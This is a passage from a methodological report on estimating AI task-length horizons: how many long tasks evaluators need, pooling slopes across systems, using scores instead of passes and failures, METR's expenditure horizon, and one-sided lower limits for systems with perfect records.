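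The share of tasks needed to meet the standard varied widely. AppWorld, which tests agents that operate apps, needed 15% of its tasks, and tau-bench, which simulates customer service, needed 25%. SWE-bench Verified needed 90%. SWE-bench Lite, another software-repair test, did not meet the standard even at 95%, because too many comparisons remained undecided. It met the standard with a smaller share of its tasks when Huang asked only whether one system was ahead by at least 5 or 10 percentage points.

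No fixed share of a suite is therefore enough for every comparison. Huang's standard also treats the full benchmark result as correct. For a suite with six long tasks, that result is uncertain, and a partial run that agrees with it could still be wrong about other tasks.

### Sharing a slope across systems

Pooling results from many AI systems can reduce the number of long tasks that evaluators need. Evaluators need more tasks when none is longer than the horizon, mostly because they estimate each system's slope separately. If they already know the slope from other systems, the number of tasks needed falls from 390 to about 110 when the longest task equals the horizon, and from 970 to about 120 when the longest task is half the horizon.

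These savings are real only if the new system has the same slope as the others. If a system passes 80% of two-hour tasks and its true slope is 0.6, its 50% horizon is about 20 hours. Evaluators who assume a slope of 0.87 will estimate about ten hours, and running more two-hour tasks will only make them more confident in that wrong estimate. Barry's finding that a shared slope predicts held-out results best is a reason to report the shared-slope estimate too, but not to rely on it alone for the newest systems.

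### Using scores instead of passes and failures

Recording only a pass or a fail discards information when a task has a meaningful score. The loss can be calculated if scores follow a bell curve with a known spread. When the pass threshold equals the system's average score, evaluators need about 1.6 times as many pass-or-fail results as scores for the same precision. When the system passes 90% of the time, they need about 2.9 times as many. Scores therefore help most when a system is close to passing everything, as long as it isn't also close to the maximum possible score.

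METR (2026) gives this gain in precision as one reason for its expenditure horizon, the budget at which people and an AI system make equal progress. In the model-training contest described earlier, METR did six long AI runs, all starting from the same record. After spending more than $10,000, it estimated horizons between zero and $3,000.

The runs also showed that a continuous score can mislead. METR tracked the best score so far, and because training times vary by chance, some apparent records were only lucky measurements. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their final programs were no faster than the starting point when METR measured them again. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had made real improvements. Evaluators who track the best score this way need to set aside some of their budget for repeat measurements.

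The method requires a problem where progress is fairly smooth and a single number can measure success. It also assumes that returns to spending on the AI system diminish faster than returns to spending on people. If they don't, the two curves may never cross, in which case there is no expenditure horizon. METR expects this assumption to fail eventually as AI systems improve.

An error in the cost of human labour may matter less when comparing models. METR argues that multiplying the human cost by a constant should roughly preserve the ratios between models' horizons if all the models' returns diminish in the same way. But all six runs used the same problem, so they can't show how the models would rank on other problems. Better scoring makes each task more informative, but evaluators still need a varied set of tasks.

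### Reporting only a lower limit

When a system passes nearly every task, a lower limit on its horizon is the easiest claim to support. If it passed all five of five independent 16-hour tasks, evaluators could conclude with 95% confidence that its pass rate at that length is above 50%, and so that its 50% horizon is longer than 16 hours. METR already has five tasks of at least 16 hours. To show the same for the 80% horizon, evaluators would need 14 passes in a row on independent tasks of that length.

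Claude Mythos Preview passed all six of AISI's long tasks, which gives a one-sided lower limit of 61% for its pass rate. If the tasks are independent and typical of their length, this supports a 50% horizon of more than eight hours under AISI's token cap. Six tasks are too few to establish that the 80% horizon is also that long, but passing all of another eight independent long tasks would establish it.

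This approach doesn't require a slope or any tasks above the horizon, but it assumes that success rates fall as tasks get longer. It can't show which of two systems with perfect records is better, and a series of lower limits doesn't give a doubling time.

The lower limit also depends on the recorded task lengths. If all five 16-hour tasks had only expert estimates with independent errors, their typical length would be uncertain by a factor of about 2.5, so a reported limit of 16 hours might really be six and a half. Evaluators would do well to spend the next part of their budget on timing people on those tasks before announcing a lower limit based on so few.
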